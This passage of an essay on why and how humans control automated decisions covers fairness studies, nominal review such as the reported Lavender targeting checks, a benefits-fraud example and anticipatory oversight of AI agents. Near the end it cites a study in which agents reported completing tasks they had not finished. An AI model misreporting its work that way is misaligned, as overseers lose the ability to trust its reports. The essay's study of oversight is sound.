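| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| The AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of the AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
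| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued having a human decide about as much as a large improvement in accuracy. They also valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified people. If they had wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued one much more at 30%, because three times as many people would have needed it.

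This fits the view that people value a fair procedure partly for its own sake, but there are other explanations. Applicants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many errors, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals cost nothing. No system in the experiment had an error rate below 10%, so the results don't show what people would want from one that was almost always right.

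With AI screening, a human sees only the applications that the AI passes, so the human can't help a qualified applicant whom the AI wrongly rejects. Yet applicants valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which a human could see every application, and the difference did not grow as errors became more common. Some applicants may have liked the idea of a human deciding without considering whether that human would ever see their application.

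It also seems to matter whether the human decides or only supervises. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with a 2023 experiment by Mireia Yurrita and others on loan decisions, in which adding a supervising human had no detectable effect on how fair people found the process. Letting applicants contest the decision did make the process seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which describes what appears to be the same result, concludes that human oversight alone may not be enough.

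Explanations can make decisions seem fairer whether or not a human makes them. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) asked 921 people to imagine that an employer had rejected them. They considered both the process and the outcome fairer when the rejection letter included an explanation, whether a human or an AI had made the decision.

*Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* found that people rated judges who relied on their own expertise as fairer and more legitimate than judges who used AI. Black participants gave higher ratings than white and Hispanic participants, and the study's possible explanation is that they see AI as a check on biased judges. If so, people who have been treated badly by human judges may find a human decision less reassuring.

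All of these studies measure how fair a decision *seems*, not how fair it is. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley in which people considered a procedure fairer if they had been able to speak, even when they spoke too late to change the decision. That may show that being heard matters in itself, but it also means an institution could make people feel fairly treated by holding hearings that never change anything.

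### Humans who only appear to decide

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, asked whether it matters if a human *appears* to be in the loop, apart from whether one really is. They count a human as being in the loop only if that person has some meaningful influence over individual cases. This gives four combinations:

| | A human influences the decision | No human influences the decision |
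|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | *Manifest humanity:* a doctor uses a scan to make a diagnosis | *Skeuomorphic humanity:* a clerk announces a decision but has no power to change it |
| **No human appears to be involved** | *Faux automation:* a delivery robot seems to drive itself, but a distant worker directs it | *Full automation:* a lottery picks the winners |

Designers call a feature "skeuomorphic" when it imitates an older version of a product, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. The clerk in the table works at a vehicle registration office and refuses a document because it is on a phone instead of paper. The driver thinks a good argument might persuade the clerk, but the clerk cannot make exceptions.

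Faux automation also happens in practice. Food delivery robots at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared to navigate on their own, but workers in Colombia sent them directions every five to ten seconds. Such arrangements can lead people to blame the wrong thing. Social media users who think software removed their posts will complain about the software, even if a human reviewer made the mistake and more automation might have prevented it.

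When a human appears to influence a decision but doesn't, people may waste their chance to object on someone who cannot help them. The public may also accept automation it would have rejected had it known. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues therefore think this false appearance harms democratic oversight as well as individuals. For example, a city's residents cannot debate whether software should decide who gets housing if they all believe that housing officers decide.

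They do not conclude that the mismatch is always bad. A robot that looks after elderly people might comfort them more if it seemed human, even if its work needed no human judgment. A human face can also help when people receive bad news. In 2019 a family was upset when a doctor used a video screen on a robot to tell a patient that he was dying. A doctor had been involved throughout, but the family felt that someone should have been in the room.

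### Is the appearance of control a kind of control?

Davidovic, citing *Strange Loops*, allows that the appearance of human control may sometimes be its only benefit. She puts "control" in quotation marks in such cases, which seems right. The appearance of control may be worth having even when the person cannot change the result, but it needs a different name and a separate justification.

Her own example is less clear-cut, because the human backup in a self-driving car may be fully able to take the wheel, and so has some control, even though statistically this makes the car no safer. Pedestrians who see someone in the driver's seat are right that a person could intervene, and are mistaken only if they think this makes them less likely to be hit. The company misleads them if it encourages that belief.

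One test of whether an appearance deceives people is whether it would still reassure them if they knew exactly what the human could do. American judges must withdraw from cases in which they appear biased, even if they would have been impartial, and the public can know this and still trust the courts more because of it. A patient can also know that software calculated a prognosis and still be glad that a doctor came to explain it. By contrast, the powerless clerk reassures only people who think the clerk can change the decision, just as a pedestrian crossing button that isn't connected to anything reassures only people who think it works.

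Stating the purpose of human control would therefore destroy the reassurance only where people trust the system because they have a false belief about the human's role. Institutions have the most reason to keep quiet in those cases, which are also the ones the public most needs to know about. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues make the related point that nobody can weigh a deception's benefits against its harms without knowing that it exists.

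Critics also argue that nominal review makes bad systems look legitimate. They quote the policy researcher Ben Wagner, who called such a reviewer "a human fig-leaf for automated decisions". A reviewer with no real power can make an agency's decisions look considered, and Green's work on government algorithms suggests that this appearance makes faulty software easier to adopt. Wang and colleagues add that job applicants have no right to make a nominal reviewer reconsider a decision.

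A weak human check may be better than none for a single decision, if the reviewer occasionally catches an error. But it may leave people worse off than openly automated decisions would if they stop demanding appeals or outside audits because they believe someone is already checking.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most serious allegations of nominal review concern Lavender, the system that Israel reportedly used to find people to attack in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account based on unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. According to the summary of that account in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), Lavender compared people's phone data, photographs, contacts and social media connections with those of known militants, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high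 scores became potential targets, and at one point there were as many as 37,000.

The sources said intelligence officers knew the system was only about 90% accurate. If that means one in ten people on the list was not a militant, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were mistakes. According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the intelligence behind the choice. One source described the staff as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

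Checking that a target is male can catch only one kind of error. Lavender's training data reportedly included some civil defence workers, so it may have learned to flag people like them, and a male civil defence worker would have passed the check. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, the reporter Yuval Abraham said that for many months the only supervision of Lavender's output was this check and an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. The sources said the army would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

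The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and did not contain a list of confirmed militants who could be attacked. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

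The two accounts could both be partly true. The army describes what its rules require, while the sources describe what officers did, and officers under pressure may not have followed the rules. A short final check might also be reasonable if analysts had already studied the target for hours, although the sources' account makes that unlikely. But the accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant.

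*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems, but finds that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which risked violations of the laws of war.

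The army's defence relies on its human analysts, whose work is a good reason to trust the process more if they examined each target independently. If the sources are right, the check could catch few mistakes, though the army could still point to it as human verification. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that one officer told the Guardian he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could not have been meant to give the people on the list a say, because they had no way to consent or object.

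Outsiders would have better grounds for trust if they knew how long reviewers spent on each case, what information they saw and how often they rejected the machine's choice. An army could show these figures to a court or a parliamentary committee without making them public. A very low rejection rate could mean either that the review was nominal or that the machine was very accurate. But if a machine is wrong about one person in ten, analysts who really examine each target should reject a fair number of them.

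## How does the purpose change who should control what, and when?

Davidovic argued that the purpose of human control determines where in a system's life the control belongs and what the person exercising it needs to know. An officer with twenty seconds to review each name, for example, can check that a target is male and little else. To do more, the officer might need other information, more time or a different place in the process, depending on what the check is for.

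She divides the life of an automated decision system into development, purchase, deployment in a particular setting, and effects on people. If the purpose is safety, she thinks control "better be situated in the deployment step". If it is democratic engagement, the people the system affects must have at least some of the control. If it is responsibility, there is more freedom in where to place control, because an institution can decide what developers, buyers and users will each answer for.

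Her rule about safety is hard to reconcile with her view that only evidence should decide where to place the human. If buyers could find a fault in a week of testing, it makes little sense to leave staff to catch it thousands of times after deployment.

Davidovic argues that people often don't need a full explanation of an AI system's behavior. This is her reply to those who want human control and often ask for AI that can explain itself, then lament that full explanations are impossible. Someone concerned with safety may only need to know the common ways the system fails, and so when not to trust it. Someone who has to anticipate how it will perform in a new environment needs to know what data it learned from. Someone who will carry responsibility needs to know enough to form a justified belief about its output.

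She gives each of these only a sentence or two, so it takes a worked case to see how far they guide a designer.

### A tool that flags benefit claims

Suppose a city receives 10,000 benefit claims a year, of which 300 are fraudulent. It buys a program that scores every claim and flags the 500 with the highest scores. Of those, 200 are fraudulent and 300 are honest, so the program misses the other 100 fraudulent claims. The city can refuse a flagged claim and fine the claimant.

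If the purpose is safety and precision, the city wants fewer false accusations and fewer missed frauds. The obvious person to put in control is an investigator who checks each flag before the office acts on it. She needs the power to clear a claim, and she needs to know the errors the program tends to make, such as misreading the income of people with seasonal jobs. But she never sees the 9,500 claims that the program passed, 100 of which are frauds. To find those, somebody has to check a random sample of the passed claims, and a sample of 500 would turn up only about five.

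Control before purchase may do more for safety than either of these checks. If half of the 300 false flags occur because the program misreads seasonal income, a buyer who tests it on old claims and makes the supplier fix the fault prevents 150 false flags a year. The buyer also needs to know about the training data, because a program trained on claims that another city's investigators chose to pursue may flag the kind of people they suspected rather than people who cheated. The city can check whether any of these people help by comparing both kinds of error with and without them.

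If the purpose is responsibility, the city first has to decide which kind it wants. It can compensate people without any individual being in control. If it wants someone it can fairly blame, the best candidate is probably the manager who approves the purchase and sets the score that triggers a flag. She can see results for the whole city, which an investigator can't, and she can switch the program off. Before signing, she needs the test results, including error rates for different groups of claimants. An auditor could then check a sample of false accusations to see how many somebody had the knowledge and power to prevent.

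Accountability requires less. The office must be able to find out why the program flagged a claim, and the auditor can test this by asking for the reasons in randomly chosen cases.

If the purpose of control is to protect dignity, the official who hears the claimant before any refusal or accusation needs the file, enough time and the power to drop the matter, but has little need to know how the program works. It may even be better to hear the claimant before looking at the score, because an official who has just read that a claimant is "high risk" may hear an ordinary explanation as an excuse. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish people who form a judgment independently of a system from those who form it through the system, even though both may hold the same position in the process.

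Success is harder to measure here. The city can count how many people got a hearing before a penalty and how long each hearing lasted, but a long hearing doesn't prove that the official listened.

Democratic engagement involves both claimants and residents. Claimants, such as a prisoner with a high risk score, need their data, the reasons for the decision and a way to get it changed. Residents need a say, through the council, before the city buys the program, and for that they need to know its expected benefits and error rates. Claimants can also discover faults together. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report a talk by Motahhare Eslami on how users of online platforms investigate and document harms that formal audits often miss. Similarly, seasonal workers who have each received an odd letter may see the pattern when they compare them.

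The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of whether this purpose is met, because it is low both when the program rarely errs and when people don't know how to appeal. It would be better to audit the claims later and count how many people with honest claims had managed to get the decision corrected.

If the purpose is institutional stability, an independent auditor who publishes how often the program and the staff make mistakes would give the public a better reason for trust than a caseworker's name at the bottom of a letter. The auditor needs access to the records and the freedom to publish, but not the power to change a decision. The city could survey residents after telling them exactly what the auditor can and can't do, so that their answers don't reflect a false impression.

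| Purpose | Who controls | When | What they must know and be able to do | How to measure success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Buyer, investigator, and someone who samples unflagged claims | Before purchase, before the office acts on a flag, and at regular intervals | Know the training data and common failures; get the program fixed, clear claims or reopen them | False accusations and missed frauds, with and without each person |
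| Responsibility and accountability | Manager who approves the program | Before purchase and throughout its use | Know the test results and get reasons for any flag; change the threshold or stop the program | Share of false accusations that somebody had the knowledge and power to prevent; share of flags the office can explain |
| Morality and dignity | Official who hears the claimant | Before any refusal or accusation | Know the file and the claimant's account; drop the matter | Hearings held before a penalty, and their length (a rough guide only) |
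| Democratic engagement and consent | Claimants; residents through the council | After a flag; before purchase | Know the relevant data and reasons, or the error rates; get a decision changed, or block the purchase | Share of wrongly flagged people who got a correction |
| Institutional stability | Independent auditor | Throughout the program's use | Know the full record; publish findings | Trust among residents who know what the auditor can do |

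In most offices, "a human in the loop" would mean roughly a caseworker who confirms flags on a screen, and that caseworker does at best part of one of these jobs.

The table also shows that knowledge and power don't have to go together, a point Crootof and colleagues make about their own list of roles. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who gives reasons needs insight into the decision but not the power to change it. A person who is there to absorb blame may need neither, though a clear purpose like this one isn't necessarily a good one.

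### When the purposes conflict

Suppose the supplier improves the program until it flags 210 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent and only 10 are honest. An official hears all 210 claimants. She clears 8 of the 10 honest ones, but 20 of the 200 fraudulent ones also persuade her to clear them. The office now makes 22 errors on flagged claims, compared with 10 if it had accepted every flag.

On a simple count of errors, safety favours dropping the hearings, because they prevent 8 false accusations a year but add 20 missed frauds. Safety favours keeping them if a false accusation is more than two and a half times as bad as a missed fraud. Even if the city thinks the errors are equally bad, someone who believes that people are owed a hearing would still keep the hearings. The council can at least debate whether 210 hearings are worth 12 extra errors a year.

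Crootof and colleagues call it "debatably worthwhile" to give up accuracy for dignity, and "probably problematic" to give it up so that somebody can take the blame. The second could happen in the benefits office if a caseworker must sign every decision and will answer for any fraud she clears, but faces little blame for accusing an honest person. Her safest course is then to confirm every flag, including those she doubts. Blaming her equally for both kinds of mistake would weaken this incentive, although she might then pass every hard case to somebody else.

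Explanations can also create a conflict. An honest claimant needs to know which facts led to the flag, but a dishonest one could use the same information to avoid a flag next year. The city could tell people which facts about them counted without publishing the formula. This helps only up to a point, because dishonest claimants, like seasonal workers, can compare letters to work out what leads to a flag.

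Some purposes can be served by the same arrangement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that an overseer is effective only if they have enough power over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. It also holds that power, knowledge and self-control are enough for moral responsibility. On this view, equipping an investigator to prevent harm also lets the city fairly hold her responsible. But a well-equipped, well-meaning investigator may still clear too many fraudulent cases, so the city still has to count her errors.

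### Ranking purposes or dividing the work

One way to rank purposes is to treat some as limits and pursue the others within them. The council could rule that nobody loses a benefit before a hearing, then choose the arrangement that makes the fewest errors within that rule. Limits suit dignity and the right to contest a decision, because these concern what the city owes each claimant. A lower error rate across the city doesn't make up for denying someone the chance to reply. Errors are easier to trade against cost or speed, because a city can have slightly more or fewer of them.

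Somebody with public authority should rank the purposes, since a software supplier shouldn't decide how many errors to accept in exchange for giving people a hearing. Crootof and colleagues describe a weaker option for lawmakers who don't want to do the ranking themselves, which is to make whoever designs or uses a system state what the human is for. For instance, a person who must stay alert in an automated truck may be there to correct the software, to preserve a job or to take the blame. To encourage honest answers, Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for companies that defend their account of the human's role well. Companies that give no account, or a false one, could face fines or a presumption of bad faith in court.

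An institution can assign the purposes to different people instead of ranking them. Baum and Laux compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. The official who must hear every claimant is a gate, while an analyst who watches the program and can suspend it is a switch. One person can be both, but she would then supervise a process she is part of, which Baum and Laux warn creates conflicts of interest and a risk of automation bias. If an office has nobody else to put on the front line, they recommend an independent overseer higher up who looks at patterns across cases. They also suggest designing the system to show the official where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

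Amsterdam divided the work in a real system much like the invented one. Its Smart Check program used 15 pieces of data to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, three different employees dealt with each application it picked out. One checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department, made the final decision. The city wrote instructions to stop staff from trusting the program too much, and trained them to use its output. The city tried the program on live applications from April to July 2023.

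The city scrapped Smart Check despite this careful division of work. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, introducing an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, says that the city revised the program after early tests showed bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot. The three employees could hardly have solved this. Someone who handles one application at a time can't see that a program treats women worse as a group, and investigators can clear an honest applicant only after putting that person through an investigation.

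It makes sense not to automate when no arrangement of people can keep a system within the limits the institution has set, but that doesn't make the old procedure fair. Before the pilot, Amsterdam's own analysis found that the program treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot's results cast doubt on the program, but they didn't show that the staff were unbiased. A city that abandons a program for this reason should test its staff's choices the same way it tested the program.

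### Why a human, what kind, and over what?

In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) extends her argument about purposes to military AI. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025), where she is a senior researcher, summarises the resulting taxonomy. The taxonomy separates the *purposes* of human involvement from its *types* and its *targets*, meaning "what exactly our policies are meant to govern". Once policymakers have settled all three, they can work out where to put people, what information those people need, and what oversight structures are suitable.

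Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives control, judgment, deliberation, and preserving human intent or values as examples of the types. They are easy to tell apart in the benefits office. An investigator who can reverse a flag has control. A panel that discusses hard cases deliberates. Someone who checks that the program still looks for what the council asked for is preserving the council's intent, and could do that well even if no claimant got a hearing.

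What the rules cover also matters. A city could write rules for the program, for how staff use it, or for the whole procedure from application to fine. Rules for the program alone would not stop the office from fining people the day after the program flags them.

The taxonomy helps policymakers ask better questions, but stating a purpose only narrows the choice of which type of control to use. According to the 2026 essay, people who want responsibility may insist on human control over the system or may accept preserving human intent, which could also help with safety. A list of purposes also can't determine which should take priority when they conflict.

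The essay's list includes safety, responsibility, dignity and institutional stability, but not democratic engagement, which was on the 2023 list. That omission is understandable in an essay about weapons, but a benefits office that used the same list would overlook the need to involve its claimants.

### Oversight as risk reduction

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, is more specific about how to organise people. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. Oversight works to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The framework then separates at least three layers, which in the benefits office might look like this:

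- **Real-time oversight.** An investigator overrides a flag before the office acts on it.
- **Systemic oversight.** An analyst looks at results across many claims and has the supplier retrain the program, or changes how staff use it.
- **Compliance oversight.** An officer checks the program against the law and the city's contracts, and can demand changes.

Amsterdam's bias problem should be handled in the systemic layer, where someone can compare groups. In every layer, overseers need to receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is practical in the time they have. An investigator with the authority to clear a claim won't use it often if she must write a four-page justification each time.

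The framework includes a template for recording all this, which its developers tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case had two official overseers, and filling in the template revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility. A city that divides its purposes among five people should expect the same problem.

The template has a field for the purpose of oversight, which Davidovic asked for, but the definition already largely sets that purpose. The working group that defined oversight chose risk reduction, which is also the aim of the EU's AI Act, although the seminar had considered other aims. Langer and colleagues report that Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar, listed reducing risk, making AI trustworthy, protecting human agency and autonomy, human-centred AI, and accountability. She also considered it useful to have a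 human re-examine a contested decision.

Choosing one purpose makes oversight easier to evaluate. The seminar's suggested measures include how the AI system performs with and without oversight, and how long it takes to resolve a problem. A hospital that wants fewer missed haemorrhages could use these measures with little adjustment.

Choosing one purpose is more limiting for a benefits office. The framework counts unfair and degrading outcomes as risks, as well as accidents. But if the office correctly refuses a claimant who cheated, and does so without a hearing, an overseer has no error to catch. If refusing someone unheard also counts as a harm that oversight should reduce, the definition covers all five purposes, but only because "risk" has come to mean anything that anyone might object to. A designer would still have to ask which objection the human is there to address.

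The framework also doesn't specify how much risk reduction is enough, and Langer and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold requires a value judgment. They leave to future research what an institution should do when meaningful oversight isn't achievable.

### Rules for the whole system

Stating the purpose of human control and choosing who exercises it does not ensure that the control works. Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people, machines and organisations, not only the person in the loop. They take three examples from American safety rules as of 2022.

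The railway rules are the most detailed. Designers of systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident must keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time. The systems must give operators enough warning before they have to act, and timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. Displays can use no more than seven colours and must show urgent information in the centre of the operator's view. Companies must also record how they expect people to perform, so that they can later compare those expectations with what happened.

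The rules for nuclear reactors are shorter, but they refer to 563 pages of Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidelines on displays, alarms and workstations. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an instrument wrongly showed that an open valve was closed, and no sensor measured how much water covered the reactor. The commission later required certain applicants for construction permits to submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles", meaning what engineers know about how people use machines.

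For some medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration requires tests to confirm that the intended users can use the device effectively. Its guidance is more about where people will use the device, such as in a noisy ward or a moving vehicle, than about what a screen should look like.

All three put duties on designers and companies, who can change the equipment, instead of just telling operators to pay attention. All three also serve safety, in fields where failures kill people. Crootof and colleagues accept that such costly regulation may be harder to justify where less is at stake, and that not all of their examples involve automation. The examples are good evidence that regulators can specify a human's job closely once they know what it is, but weaker evidence that this would work for dignity. Rules can guarantee a claimant an interpreter, a private room and half an hour with an official,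 but rules like these can't make the official take the claimant seriously.

The city could still borrow the railway rule about assumptions. Suppose the supplier calculated its error figures by assuming that an investigator spends twenty minutes on each flag, but the office's workload allows only four minutes. If the supplier has to write that assumption down, the manager can see the mismatch before she signs.

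She could also require the program to handle corrections according to who makes them. Crootof and colleagues describe a diagnostic program that would respond differently to a doctor who notices one error, the head of a practice who has found a pattern of errors, and a hospital administration deciding when to use the program. In the benefits office, an investigator's correction would clear one claim, a supervisor's report about seasonal workers would suspend every similar flag until somebody had checked the program, and a council vote would switch the program off.

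## What can human control mean for AI agents that act without step-by-step approval?

The benefits office's program flagged each suspicious claim, which gave a person an obvious moment to step in. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps that it chooses itself, using tools such as email or a web browser, often without an obvious moment for a person to step in.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines requests that seem unimportant and passes on whatever needs her attention. It deals with dozens of items an hour.

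Suppose an AI agent answers 40 messages an hour over an eight-hour day, or 320 in all. If the person overseeing it spends a minute checking each reply, that takes more than five hours, and she might as well answer the messages herself.

She could look at weekly totals instead, but these could hide a problem. Suppose the agent declined 12 of 20 meeting requests from students who wanted supervision and 24 of 80 from everyone else. The total, 36 of 100, sounds reasonable, and each refusal had a good reason, usually that the student had asked at short notice and the slot was taken. Yet she considers mentoring one of her main duties and would never have agreed to turn students away twice as often as other people. Counting students separately would show the problem, but only after the agent had sent them 12 refusals, and only if somebody had thought to do it.

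Similarly, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has a good reason to read it. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would allow.

### Rules beforehand, inspection afterwards

Baum and colleagues conclude that reacting to what an agent has done, whether case by case or in bulk, is not enough. They propose adding "anticipatory" oversight. The person in charge, whom they call the principal, writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, lets the agent act within it, then inspects the results and revises the agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for the research leader might look like this:

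- **Purposes.** Keep her diary workable, but put supervision ahead of interviews.
- **Limits of authority.** The agent may turn down journalists, but may not send unpublished work outside the group.
- **Considerations.** Where no rule settles the matter, the agent should weigh her commitment to mentoring and the group's reputation.
- **Escalation conditions.** The agent must stop and ask her when it is unsure, or before it declines the same student twice in a month.

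The proposal draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of what people do when they supervise a machine instead of operating it. They plan the task, teach the machine, monitor it, intervene and learn from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, and with an agent it also defeats the point of delegating. Baum and colleagues therefore shift most of the human's work to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

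Managers already delegate to their staff in this way. But a new assistant learns a lot from coworkers and conversation, and Baum and colleagues think that nobody can rely on an agent to do the same, so the leader has to write down her priorities. They may overstate the contrast, because a current language model would probably guess that professors care about their students. But that general guess isn't enough to determine how this professor wants to weigh a student's meeting against a funder's deadline.

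She also cannot foresee everything. An agent permitted to turn down unsolicited media requests might refuse a long-standing collaborator who writes to her as a journalist. The agenda should therefore give reasons as well as rules, so that the agent can make exceptions, and she should expect to keep revising it. After the first week, she might add the rule about students and then check whether the refusals changed. She could also test a draft on simulated mail before giving the agent access to her real account.

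Writing an agenda does not make an agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build limits into how it makes decisions, or restrict it from outside, for instance by withholding permission to send attachments. Outside restrictions are probably the most dependable for simple rules, because they work even if the agent misunderstands the rule, but permission settings can't express an instruction like "take mentoring seriously".

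### Checkpoints for approval

The escalation conditions involve a human in a few of the agent's actions. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether this oversight still works. OpenAI designed its web-browsing agent Operator to ask users to confirm actions with real-world effects, to make them watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and to refuse some risky tasks.

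The threshold for requiring approval affects how carefully a person can review each request. The research leader's agent takes about 1,600 actions in a five-day week. If 2% of them need her approval, she gets 32 requests and can think about each. If 20% do, she gets 320 and may soon start approving them without reading. Anthropic and Perplexity have warned of this "approval fatigue". Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be changing how they oversee it rather than giving up oversight.

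Checkpoints applied to one action at a time would miss the problem with the students, because declining a single meeting is neither high-stakes nor irreversible. A condition on the running total would catch it, such as requiring the agent to ask before declining a third student in one week, but somebody has to know in advance which total matters.

Some developers and regulators favour relaxing the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible if the agent's record covers the kind of action in question. For example, scheduling a thousand meetings well is poor evidence that an agent will handle a harassment complaint properly.

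Being able to stop an agent or reverse its actions also helps, especially if the agent can't interfere with the off switch. But some effects can't be reversed. Although the leader can restore a cancelled meeting, she can't make six people forget a manuscript they have read.

### Following distant reasons

Baum and colleagues present the agenda as a way to make an agent track distant reasons as well as near ones, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed for cars. The mail agent responds well to near reasons, such as a slot being taken, but not to the leader's commitment to mentoring. That commitment concerns a pattern over weeks, so the agent needs to have it before handling the first message. The leader can test whether the agent tracks the commitment by giving it the same simulated mail with and without the commitment in the agenda. If the agent refuses the same requests both times, it isn't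 tracking the commitment.

Veluwenkamp worries that tracking shared moral reasons cannot show who is in control. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in the agenda come from the principal's roles. She has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to mentor as the supervisor of these students, so the agent is tracking *her* reasons.

The reply works less well when people share a role. If two professors supervise the same student, both have the same reason to make time for the student. One differs from the other because she wrote the agenda and can change it. Telling them apart this way looks more like tracing, which Veluwenkamp thought should settle responsibility anyway.

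### Answering for harm without fault

If the agent harms somebody, Baum and colleagues hold the principal to "strict moral answerability", an idea that one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, developed earlier. The people harmed may demand the principal's reasons. Her answerability is strict because she owes them a reply even if she did nothing wrong.

The leader can owe a reply without deserving blame. She might justify the refusals to a student by showing that the other commitments were more urgent. She might offer an excuse, conceding that the agenda had a gap but explaining why she could not reasonably have noticed it. She might deny that the agent caused the harm, or that preventing it was part of her role. If she can give none of these replies, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

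The philosopher David Shoemaker would not go this far. He holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Suppose a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen. The leader had no such opportunity, so on his view she is not answerable for the leak. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity is enough. The leader could have taken precautions against leaks in general, which is a way of responding to the reasons against leaking.

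Kiener's reply depends on how broadly the harm is described. The leader could guard against "leaks of unpublished drafts", but if the category is "harm caused by email", she would have to answer for almost anything. Her role narrows the category only as far as her duties are clear.

Strict answerability is closer to accountability than to responsibility, because it gives people an explanation but not necessarily someone to blame or punish. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation.

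### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues also classify what can go wrong and who is accountable for it. The examples here apply their categories to the research leader's agent.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification:** the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She never mentions students | The leader |
| **Translation:** the system fails to put the agenda into a form the agent can use | "Supervision usually comes first" becomes a rule with no exceptions | The provider of the agent |
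| **Compliance:** the agent does not act on the agenda | It sends out a manuscript despite a clear ban | The provider |
| **Inspection:** nobody properly compares the agent's record with the agenda | She skips the weekly review, or the logs are unreadable | The leader in the first case, the provider in the second |

One harm can involve several of these failures. The leader and the provider may then both be fully answerable, because one person's duty to explain does not reduce anyone else's. Baum and colleagues call this an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Somebody still has to decide who should reply first, or the leader and the provider might each send the student to the other.

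It may also be hard to tell the failures apart. A refused student sees the same email whether the agenda was bad or the agent ignored it. To find out which happened, the leader needs records she can read and compare with the agenda, and these should include more than the agent's own reports. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not.

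The method works only if the system can represent the agenda as reasons, keep records that a person can realistically inspect, and put revisions into effect promptly and reliably. Baum and colleagues think the evidence suggests that agents don't yet meet these conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and can't have it, organisations should postpone using them.

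### Luck and empty paperwork

One objection is that how we judge the principal depends on luck. Suppose two research leaders write identical agendas with a small gap. One receives a message that exposes the gap, and a student suffers, while the other never receives such a message. It seems unfair to call only the first agenda inadequate.

Baum and colleagues accept that their approach shifts moral luck without removing it. The unlucky leader has to answer for the harm, but if a careful person could have missed the gap, she has an excuse and does not deserve blame. She is still the only one of the two leaders who has to face a student and explain, which Baum and colleagues regard as part of what people accept when they take on a role.

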